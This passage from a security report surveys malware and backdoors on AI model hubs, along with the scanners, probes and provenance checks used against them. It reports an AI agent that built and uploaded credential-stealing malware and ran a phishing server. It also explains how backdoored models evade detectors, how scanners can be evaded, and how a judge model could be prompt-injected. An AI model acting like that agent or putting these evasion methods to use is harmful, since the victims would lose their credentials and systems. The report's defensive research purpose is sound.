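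The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On the 12 Llama models with the fixed reply, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner would be practical for a whole hub. Zero false alarms out of 13 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 20%, and even a much lower rate would be a problem. Suppose a hub scans a million models, 100 of which have backdoors. If the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it will produce 88 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones.

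Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor always gives the same reply, and may miss some kinds of trigger. The company recommends using it alongside other defenses. The method may also struggle with backdoors written directly into the weights, because the model may have no poisoned examples to repeat.

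Outside researchers have questioned how often models reveal their poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model with a different backdoor, activated by people who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but it suggests that vague triggers are much harder to recover than fixed strings.

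### Does the tester need to know what to look for?

Microsoft designed its scanner for a tester who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behavior. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that this approach cannot work against a well-made backdoor, because normal models already contain countless rules that look like backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" completely changes the model's behavior, but nobody minds. A tester therefore has to know which changes would be harmful.

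Microsoft's results partly support this objection. Its search for candidate triggers did not depend on the hidden behavior, but its last step used a code-checking tool to identify the models that wrote insecure code. A scanner without a suitable test for the behavior could find the right trigger but fail to flag it.

Even testers who know which harmful behavior to look for often fail to find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues built *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They tested the true trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens and ranked each by how often it produced the harmful behavior. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but this measures only how well the test identifies a trigger already on the list. Three methods that searched for the trigger from scratch never found it, though they found other strings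 that made the model misbehave.

The backdoor training had left some models easy to manipulate in general. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens made it classify harmful requests as safe. This can alert a tester to a problem even if the trigger stays hidden, but it also suggests that the test models were crude. Hughes and colleagues think a serious attacker would avoid such side effects, so detection is probably harder in real cases than these results suggest.

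Tanveer's scanner labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and never gave a clean model that label. But it labeled the fifth "suspicious," along with all 17 clean models. A scanner like this can help an investigator confirm a suspicion, but it can't show that a model is safe.

### Catching the behavior while the model runs

Another approach is to wait until the trigger appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers read the internal activity of their sleeper agents with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a score. The examples used to set up the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. Even so, the probe scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

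A probe like this can detect a backdoor when it activates, but it does not show beforehand whether a model contains one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker who knows about the probe could train a backdoor to evade it, and that the result may not carry over to other models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had similar success separating triggered from ordinary prompts inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already had triggered prompts to study.

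With agents, it may be easier to watch what the model does. The hidden request in *SilentCall* did not appear in the agent's reply, but it had to go through the software that runs the agent's tools, where a monitor could catch it. As Tanveer points out, a model's request to use a tool is only text until that software carries it out, so strict permissions can make a backdoor harmless even if nobody knows it exists.

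Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger is less dependable. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of their models' attention heads, the success rate of refusal-disabling backdoors fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. Backdoors that made the models write negatively were harder to remove. They worked more often after the researchers deleted 90% of a model, even though the model then did no better than chance on the knowledge test.

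### Has anyone found backdoored weights in real use?

No publicly documented attack on a model hub has used a backdoor in the weights. The known examples of malicious weights on Hugging Face come from researchers, such as PoisonGPT and the two models that Microsoft downloaded for its test, one of which has "ihateyou" in its name.

Attackers on the hub have used code and chat templates instead. In May 2026, for instance, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported a fake OpenAI release with a Python file that installed password-stealing software. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, describes a malicious "model" from March that had no real weights, only a small pickle file. Such attacks give criminals access to a computer as soon as someone runs the file. A backdoor in the weights normally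 does nothing until it is triggered, and it can do little more than produce text unless the user has connected the model to tools. These limits probably explain why criminals have not bothered with such backdoors so far.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Tools that look for malicious code cannot find a backdoor made of ordinary weights, and a victim might take a rare bad answer for a normal mistake. Even Microsoft's scanner missed 6 of the 47 backdoors in its own test, most of which the researchers had planted.

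## How often are malicious models found, and what have they done?

Researchers rarely find clearly malicious models on Hugging Face. One scan in 2024 found 91 among 705,000 models, or about one in 7,700. Some scanners flag tens of thousands of models, but they count any model that could run code, including harmless ones. Most of the known malicious models tried to steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or give an attacker control of the computer. Their pages recorded hundreds of thousands of downloads, many of them probably fake, but the damage researchers have observed in the main campaigns is only nine computers that mined cryptocurrency and about $5,000 in the attacker's wallet.

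### What the large scans counted

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, the tool that found the 91 models. It ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from pickle files and Keras models with Lambda layers, then traces what the code does with data. For example, code that reads saved browser passwords might be harmless, but it probably isn't if it also sends them to a web address.

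Some of the 91 models stole browser passwords or gathered information about the computer. Others opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker run commands on it. MalHug also checked datasets, because some came with a Python script that ran by default when someone loaded the dataset. It found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets, or about one in 20,000.

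The security company Protect AI has scanned the hub's public models since October 2024 under a partnership with Hugging Face. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the results up to April 1, 2025, when the company had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. An earlier Protect AI scan looked only for models that use functions able to run arbitrary code.

| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Number found | Approximate share |
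|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, earlier scan | More than 400,000 models | Models able to run arbitrary code | 3,354 | 1 in 120 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,000 models | Models with malicious code | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Models with an "unsafe" or "suspicious" issue | 51,700 | 1 in 27 |

### Why the totals differ so much

Protect AI's 2025 rate is nearly 300 times MalHug's, mainly because the two tools look for different things. Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent," since attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is reasonable for a company deciding what to block, but it also flags models that nobody has tampered with.

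Protect AI publishes its findings in a database that labels models safe, suspicious or unsafe. Anyone can dispute a finding, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*. The total of 51,700 includes both suspicious and unsafe models, so it does not show how many Protect AI considered dangerous.

JFrog, which also scans the hub, says its method removes 96% of other scanners' false positives. That is a share of the false warnings, not of all warnings. If 500 out of 1,000 warnings were false, the method would remove 480 and leave 520.

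Totals also depend on whether they count warnings, versions or repositories. If a harmless repository has three pickle files that each set off a warning, and the owner replaces all three twice with files that do the same, that makes nine warnings and three versions but only one repository. Protect AI flagged 51,700 models with a total of 352,000 issues, an average of nearly seven each.

Counts of malicious models include researchers' test uploads. In early 2024, JFrog flagged about 100 models that did something hidden when loaded. It told reporters that only 10 were "truly malicious," according to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, and most of the others appeared to be harmless demonstrations. Some test uploads are easy to recognize. Zhou, who spoke on the subject at a 2024 security conference, labeled one upload "a malware model deployed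 here just for research demonstration." Hugging Face links to a repository that demonstrates its scanners' warnings.

Scans can also miss malicious models. MalHug did not examine the Python files that `trust_remote_code` allows to run, and several of the attacks described below used such files. A scan on a single day misses models the hub has already removed. For example, Düzgün reported five malicious GGUF models from a scan on November 26, 2026, two days after Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories from a different campaign.

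These rates don't measure a user's chance of downloading a malicious model, because a few models get most of the downloads. The risk is probably lower than the rates suggest for someone who uses only well-known models from their original developers, and higher for someone who tries whatever is new on the trending page.

### Pickle attacks from 2024 to early 2026

Most of the early cases used pickle. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 95% of the models JFrog flagged in 2024 were in PyTorch's format and the rest were Keras models. Around 20% opened a reverse shell. One of these connected to an address on a South Korean research network, according to the news site The Hacker News. A researcher may therefore have uploaded the model, though an attacker could also have taken over a computer on that network.

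Heise's *Hugging Face* reports that in 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more pickle models that opened reverse shells, an attack it called nullifAI.

Other attackers took advantage of interest in a new release. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (Peles) describes an upload that posed as the successor to DeepSeek's popular R1 model. Loading it installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by doing calculations. One clue was that the fake used PyTorch's format, while DeepSeek publishes its models in safetensors. Rapid7, another security company, found attackers using pickle-based models on the hub to install remote access trojans, which let someone control a computer from elsewhere.

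Some of these uploads reached few people. The fake Qwen2 model that halaali198 found in March 2026 had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Its pickle file opened a reverse shell to a server in Singapore. Hugging Face removed the model after the report.

### The fake OpenAI release that topped the trending list

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. By May 7, a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` was offering a fake version. Its model card was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation. HiddenLayer found that the main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

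The script first displayed fake training results, so it looked like a normal program for loading a model. It then called a function that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window, though the function's name suggested that it checked the files for damage. The attacker could change the command without editing the repository.

The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed without showing an error. On Windows, it asked for administrator rights, told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the next download, and started a program that collected:

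- passwords and cookies saved in web browsers
- login data for the chat service Discord
- cryptocurrency wallets and their recovery phrases
- settings for software that connects to other servers
- pictures of everything on the user's screens

Safetensors and restricted loading would not have helped, because the victim started the script by hand.

In less than 18 hours, the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated." Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The fake popularity may have attracted real users by moving the repository up the list.

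Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script on April 24, about two weeks earlier. Their names suggested versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account without a password or a second login step.

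### Cryptocurrency miners in fake Qwen2 models

A campaign that began in September 2026 targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which attackers can use to mine cryptocurrency. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes Pluto Security's findings.

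The attacker disguised the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. An administrator might load a model like this to check that a new server works. If the administrator had set `trust_remote_code=True`, the repository's Python code ran before any weights loaded, so the attacker did not need to exploit a software flaw.

The most popular of the fakes, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a miner, disguised it as a normal Linux process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed miners that other attackers had installed. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version tried to escape from its container, the isolated environment in which many servers run a program, and take over the whole machine.

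Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. By October 28, `qwen2-tiny` accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face had blocked `qwen2-tiny` by the time Antipov's article appeared on October 31, but a copy from another account was still available.

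The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The attacker may still have other access to a server after the miner is stopped, so Antipov's article recommends checking the server for signs of a break-in and replacing any passwords or keys stored there.

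Comments in simplified Chinese, servers at Alibaba Cloud and the hours of activity suggest a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money. Nobody has identified the person or group.

### The credential stealer that an AI agent built

On November 24, 2026, a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which looked like a fine-tuned version of a small Meta model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings.

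The fake model had three ways to run its code: Python files that needed `trust_remote_code=True`, two malicious pickle files, and a chat template that tried to escape its usual restrictions. PyTorch's current default settings block the pickle files. Transformers blocks the template, but some servers process templates without that protection.

The code looked for passwords and access keys in the settings of the server that loaded the model, then saved whatever it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A server that downloads models needs access to Hugging Face anyway, so a company watching for connections to unknown websites might not notice the theft.

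Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and published its secrets. The data showed that the agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and included the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and a list of its tasks. Among other things, the agent was running a phishing server to trick people into giving away their passwords.

The same account then uploaded nine faulty repositories to test how software loads tokenizers. About five hours after the first fake model, the account, now under a different name, published a second fake model with no weights. This one seemed to target a particular system for running models.

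Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data from any real victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The mistake made this attack unusually easy to investigate, but an agent that can publish 13 repositories in a day can try again under another name with little effort.

### Ordinary malware on the hub

Attackers also use Hugging Face as a free web host. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that JFrog found 3,501 Spaces advertising game cheats and bots. Spaces usually host AI demonstrations but can also serve ordinary web pages. These pages led to 1,559 GitHub repositories.

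JFrog followed one link, for a supposed Roblox tool, to a page that told visitors to paste a command into Windows or run an installer. The installer contained a program that collects browser passwords and login data for Roblox and the game store Steam. JFrog did not observe the program on a victim's computer.

The pages affect people looking for game cheats, not people loading models. An Android campaign in early 2026 likewise used the hub to host ordinary malware. Such cases can still end up in counts of malicious models. For example, the accounts behind the game-cheat pages also held 201 model repositories, some containing the same pages and others empty.

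The fake OpenAI release falls in between. It targeted people who wanted a model, but the malware came from a separate script, not from loading weights.

### What downloads say about victims

As with the poisoned GGUF files, a download count doesn't show how many people ran the malicious code. Automated systems and security researchers also download models, and attackers can inflate the count with fake downloads, as they probably did for the fake OpenAI release. Even a real download may do nothing if the malicious code doesn't work on the user's operating system or the user leaves `trust_remote_code` off.

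The Qwen2 campaign's known earnings were about $5,000, or about 16 cents for each of its 32,000 downloads. The attacker would probably have earned far more if many of those downloads had led to months of mining on powerful graphics cards. But the attacker may have had other wallets, and the reverse shells could have caused harm that the mining earnings don't reflect.

Download counts can also understate the risk. A company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of servers, and a single server may store credentials that give access to all of a business's data.

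Victims' losses are mostly unknown. The $5,000 is what the attacker earned, and the owners of the computers may have lost more in electricity and computing time. The reports on the fake OpenAI release and the game-cheat pages don't include the number of infected computers or the amount of money stolen. Losses from stolen passwords are especially hard to trace back to a model, because a thief can sell the passwords or wait months before using them.

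## How well do scanners catch malicious models?

Scanners catch most malicious models that use well-known methods, but they miss many that attackers design to get past them. In one test, two widely used scanners, PickleScan and ModelScan, caught 94% and 89% of the malicious models. In another test, neither caught any of the 3,000 malicious models. Scanners also flag harmless models, and because malicious models are rare, nearly all the warnings on a large hub can be false.

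### What Hugging Face scans, and what a warning does

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs a repository's files through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes the repository. The networking company Cisco has announced that it will provide this scanning using an updated version of ClamAV. Hugging Face notes that ordinary ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, so a second scan lists the functions and classes that each pickle file imports, and the hub shows this list to visitors.

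Hugging Face also displays results from three outside scanners. Protect AI's Guardian looks for pickle, Keras and other exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog's scanner takes apart any code it finds in a model and traces what the code does with data. SecurityBrief reported in March 2025 that this method had found 25 malicious models that other scanners missed. VirusTotal (2025) added its results that October.

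JFrog aimed to reduce false alarms. It gives the example of a harmless test file that the hub's other scanners flagged as unsafe, even though the filename included a note that any detection would be a false positive.

When a scanner rates a file "unsafe", Hugging Face labels the file, puts a warning on the repository, and advises the owner to remove the file, but people can still download it. Qin and colleagues found a repository that contained a file labeled "unsafe" and had about 600,000 downloads a month. A user who loads a model with one line of code may never visit the page with the label. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that users have "little to no protection" when they download a model from a public source. Hugging Face can also disable a repository, but in many of the known cases it did so only after outside researchers reported an attack.

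A file without a label may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in recent, popular repositories, and 685 of them (7%) had no valid scan result.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

The simplest scanners read a pickle file without running it and check the functions it references against a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of forbidden functions. This method is fast, but Python and its libraries contain many functions that can run a command indirectly, and no denylist includes them all.

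Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, uses an allowlist, as PyTorch's restricted loading does, and flags every function that isn't on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist with a blocklist and leaves users to judge any function that is on neither list.

In Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face had labeled 5,840 pickle files "safe," 2,998 (about a third) "caution" and 21 "unsafe." The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless. Most were versions of the YOLO image models, which use `getattr`. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which users see so many warnings about harmless files that they stop checking.

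Liu and colleagues also measured how easily attackers can get past these lists. They tested PickleScan, ModelScan and the two services that Hugging Face ran at the time, its own pickle scan and Protect AI's. They looked for three kinds of weakness:

- A scanner may not find the pickle data, because AI frameworks accept models in many kinds of packaging. Of 22 routes by which five frameworks load pickle data, all four scanners missed 19.
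- A malformed file can make a scanner stop with an error, even though the framework still loads the file. Seven of nine such files got past every scanner.
- A file can use a function that is missing from the denylist. The researchers found 133 suitable functions, most of them with the help of a language model. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all.

Protect AI updated its scanner in response, and Keras closed one of the loading routes. Nvidia fixed one route in its NeMo toolkit but postponed work on another, because it could not find a fix that left the software usable.

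The scanners have since improved, but only partly. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested newer versions on 15 ways of calling dangerous functions, some of them well known, and 10 ways of packaging a malicious file. PickleScan caught 11 of the 15 calling methods and 3 of the 10 packaging methods. The fake Qwen2 model from March 2026 used a packaging method that Liu and colleagues had described, and Ali and Case believe this was the method's first documented use in a real attack.

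### Working out what a library needs

PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single allowlist with one for each library, based on the library's source code. PickleBall substitutes a placeholder for anything a file names that isn't on the list, and stops the program if it tries to use the placeholder. Creating each list took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it slowed loading by 1.75%.

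PickleBall is a restricted loader, so it blocks attacks that a scanner would only warn about. But it sometimes blocks harmless models, for example because a file refers to a class by an unexpected name or needs code from an older version of the library. Someone has to tell PickleBall which library and model class to analyze, which makes it hard to use on a whole hub. It covers only the loading of pickle files. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into an attack, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no case.

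### Running the model and watching it

The third approach is to run the model on an isolated machine and watch its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file or connect to a network. An attacker can disguise the code in the model file, but code that steals a password still has to read the password and send it somewhere.

Ali and Case's ModelShield, from November 2026, loads a model, gives it a made-up input such as an image or a sentence, and compares its system calls with 195 attack patterns. Single actions are often harmless, such as when a model reads a settings file and separately downloads its weights. ModelShield therefore checks whether actions are connected, for instance whether the amount of data sent roughly matches the amount read from a private file.

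Digregorio and colleagues took the opposite approach in MOAT by listing what models normally do. Ordinary programs vary too much for such a list, but most models loaded with the same framework make similar requests. For each framework and stage, 4 to 21 entries were enough to describe normal behavior, and MOAT reports anything else. In one test, it caught all 31 demonstration attacks without rules written for them. By contrast, after the flaw in Keras's safe mode became public in 2025, Protect AI added a rule for it, but other scanners on the hub still missed the attack weeks later.

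Running a model and watching what it does catches an attack only if the attack happens during the test. An attack may need a particular date, input, operating system or software package. Digregorio and colleagues left out about 12% of the model files they collected because they had not installed the software those files needed. Malicious code could also check for monitoring and do nothing if it finds any. MOAT has no defense against this, though its developers knew of no real model that does it.

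### One test set, different winners

Several research groups have used the 252 harmless and 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues collected. The results below come from the Kellas study and from Ali and Case's. For the two restricted loaders, a false alarm means the loader blocked a harmless model.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious models missed (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
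| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 5 | 16 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Allowlist | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model, watches for a few system calls | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model, looks for patterns | 37 | 0 |

ModelShield's 37 misses overstate how often it fails to catch harmful code. In 23 cases the code ran but did nothing harmful, and in 16 of those it only printed a message. Another nine models needed Windows or software that was not installed, four had broken code, and one was not malicious. With the missing software installed, ModelShield caught five more.

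The scores therefore depend on whether code that only prints a message counts as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues thought it should not, so they relabeled as benign 21 models that only printed a message or failed harmlessly. MOAT's misses then fell from 21 to zero, while PickleBall's false alarms rose from 52 to 73 on their slightly different version of the test set. Counting harmless code as malicious suits a company that wants no hidden code in its models, while an investigator looking for real attacks is better served by excluding it.

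A scanner's results also depend on how researchers run it. In Digregorio and colleagues' test, Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 96 harmless ones. In Ali and Case's test, it caught 2 malicious models and flagged all 252 harmless ones, partly because it could not read PyTorch's packaging.

### ShadowPickle: attacks that bring their own code

For *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun built 3,000 malicious models that use code from outside the model file. This code comes from a public software package, from another file in the repository, or from a package that replaces a trusted part of Python. They also tested 3,000 popular models that they assumed were harmless.

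| Tool | Malicious models caught (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

PickleScan raised no false alarms, but that means little because the researchers had used Hugging Face's own scan results to help choose the harmless models. Fickling detected every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. Restricted loading stopped every attack of the first two kinds but caught only 39 of the 1,000 models that relied on a replaced part of Python, because the replaced code kept a name that was on the allowlist.

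Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples to four hubs. Hugging Face's own pickle scan marked the first two kinds as suspicious and missed the third, while the other four scanners there missed all three. OpenCSG did not scan the uploads, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner designed for models.

These attacks require more steps from the victim than a normal malicious model does. The victim has to install the attacker's package, or download an extra file and turn off restricted loading. Installing a stranger's package is a serious risk whatever the model file contains. But model cards sometimes tell users to install packages, and 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories included an installation list. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that hubs scan these lists too. They also improved Fickling and restricted loading by patching both to check whether trusted parts of Python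 had changed.

### DITTO: judging how a function is used

In October 2026, Qin and colleagues introduced DITTO, which is designed to reduce false alarms by checking what a function does in context. It steps through the instructions in a pickle file without running the risky ones, picks out the steps that matter for security, and passes them to a language model for assessment. If `getattr` only fetches a normal part of an image model, the language model can classify that use as harmless.

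In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO missed no attacks and averaged seven false alarms (0.7%). PickleScan also missed none of the attacks it could scan but flagged 28.7% of the harmless models. ModelScan missed 8.4% of the attacks and could not scan about a fifth of the files. The comparison favors DITTO somewhat because the researchers included files they already knew caused trouble for other scanners.

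DITTO's results also depend on which model acts as the judge. The figures above are for an open-weight DeepSeek model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 attacks, but with a small Gemini model it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file telling the judge to ignore the danger. This failed in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated version might succeed.

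### Why most warnings can be false

As with backdoor detectors, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. The November 2026 scan for poisoned GGUF files found 5 malicious repositories among 3,273,389. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 5
- False alarms: 3,273,384 × 0.001, or about 3,270
- Chance that a given alarm is real: 5 ÷ 3,278, or about 0.15%

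The true number of malicious repositories is probably higher, because that scan looked for only some kinds of attack. But even if there were 500, only about 13% of the alarms would be real.

Ali and Case saw the same problem when they checked 10,000 Hugging Face models with four scanners that inspect files without running them. At least one scanner flagged 565 of the models. Manual checks confirmed that 8 of those were malicious, and the other 557 were false positives.

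ModelShield raised no false alarms in 252 cases, which is statistically consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, or 39,000 false alarms across the hub's 3.27 million repositories. The evidence that MOAT rarely raises false alarms is stronger. Digregorio and colleagues ran it on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, and all 23 files it flagged were malicious. At the same level of confidence, its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.004%, or roughly 126 false alarms across the hub. However, the test covered only the loading of PyTorch and Keras files, and nobody knows how many malicious models MOAT missed.

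### What hubs can do with imperfect scanners

A hub that automatically deleted every model its scanners flagged would remove thousands of harmless ones. Attaching a warning is more cautious, but users then have to work out which warnings are false alarms.

Hubs could instead scan in stages. Suppose a hub first narrows its search to 10,000 suspicious uploads, perhaps from new accounts with names that resemble famous ones, and these include all five malicious repositories. The same 0.1% error rate would then give only about 10 false alarms. A hub could also use a fast scanner first and run only the flagged models in isolation. ModelShield averages 17.8 seconds per model, so checking the 565 flagged models would take one machine under three hours, compared with about two days for all 10,000. However, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

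Running every model is also possible for a large hub. One copy of ModelShield can check about 4,856 models a day, so 100 copies could get through 3.27 million in about a week. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models from Hugging Face and found 41 malicious ones, then found 105 more in a longer run that ended in August 2026. They classed four of the 146 as real malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model from March, and these were the others:

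- A fake adapter collected details about the computer and its settings, then sent them to outside servers.
- A fake version of the small language model MiniLM started a command shell when loaded. ModelShield detected it within an hour of its upload, after 126 downloads.
- A fake Llama model searched the user's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield found it three hours after its upload, and Hugging Face disabled it.

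Among the older scanners, ModelScan caught 29% of the first 41 models, PickleScan 56% and Fickling 80%. ModelShield caught all 41, but the comparison is unfair because the list contains only models that ModelShield had found. In the 10,000-model sample, ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 confirmed malicious models.

### What a scan result means for a user

A false alarm usually causes much less trouble for a user than for a hub. If a repository offers both a flagged pickle file and a safetensors version, the user can take the safetensors version. When there is no alternative, the user can check which function caused the warning and whether the library normally needs it. A user who cannot tell should load the file only on an isolated machine.

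A clean result means only that certain scanners found nothing they recognized in one version of the files. Simple checks, such as looking at file size, can sometimes reveal what a scanner missed. For example, the fake Qwen2 model's weight file was about 10 kilobytes, while a real model of that type would need around 300 megabytes.

A clean scan also doesn't reveal what the model has learned. These scanners look for code that attacks the computer, and Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change a model's answers. Watching system calls doesn't help either, because a backdoored coding model makes the same ones whether it writes a secure program or an insecure one.

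## How can you know where a model came from?

To know where a model came from, a user needs to know who published its files, whether anyone has changed them since, and which models and data were used to build it. A cryptographic signature can show who published the files and whether they have changed, but few publishers currently sign their models. A signature doesn't show what a model was built from, so users mostly depend on the uploader's description, which is often incomplete.

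### Why a name is weak evidence

A repository's name combines an account name and a model name, as in `meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf`. Two accounts can't share a name, but anyone can register a similar account name and copy the model's name exactly. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar et al., 2025) gives the example of `facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf`. Meta used to be called Facebook, so the name looks plausible, and a tool that looks for spelling mistakes would miss it. An attacker can also register a company's exact name before the company does, as Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes.

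In 2025, researchers compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones. They found 1,574 suspicious lookalikes, or about one in 650, and about 10% of those showed signs of being harmful. They also found lookalike names for 302 of 127,011 organizations, and judged roughly 15 clearly malicious. Most lookalikes are probably not meant to deceive, since people often name a derivative after the original.

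To reduce false alarms, Jiang and colleagues built a tool that finds similar names and then checks other details, such as whether the two projects share a maintainer. This cut the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. They also studied 240 confirmed attacks on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code. In 32 of them, the attacker added the malware at least five days after the first release, so a lookalike that is harmless today may become malicious later.

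Even the correct name can lead to the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an account on Hugging Face closed, anyone could register its name. They work for Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, and describe two ways to exploit this:

- If the owner deletes the account, programs that load its models stop working. An attacker who recreates the account and the model names gets them working again, but with the attacker's files.
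- If the owner first moves the models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name. Everything keeps working after the old account closes, so users have no reason to update their code. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same code loads the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose catalogs include models from Hugging Face. In each catalog, they found models whose authors no longer had accounts. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. Both services ran it, which gave the researchers access to the environment hosting the model. Google's data science site Kaggle also listed vulnerable models, and thousands of open-source projects referred to names that anyone could claim.

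Google now scans its catalog daily and blocks models whose authors have disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano said in September 2025 that the risk still existed, though they described no attacks other than their own demonstrations.

### Pinning a model to one version

Pinning means telling the library to load one exact version of a model. It protects against both later changes and reused names:

1. The user opens the repository's history and picks a version, ideally one they have already scanned and tested.
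2. They copy its commit hash, a long code that Git calculates from the files and the earlier history. Changing any file produces a different hash.
3. They add the hash to the loading call, as in `from_pretrained("Author/ModelName", revision="abcdef1234567890")`.
4. The library requests that version. If the owner has uploaded new files, the user still gets the old ones. If a stranger has taken over the name and uploaded something else, the requested version does not exist and loading fails.

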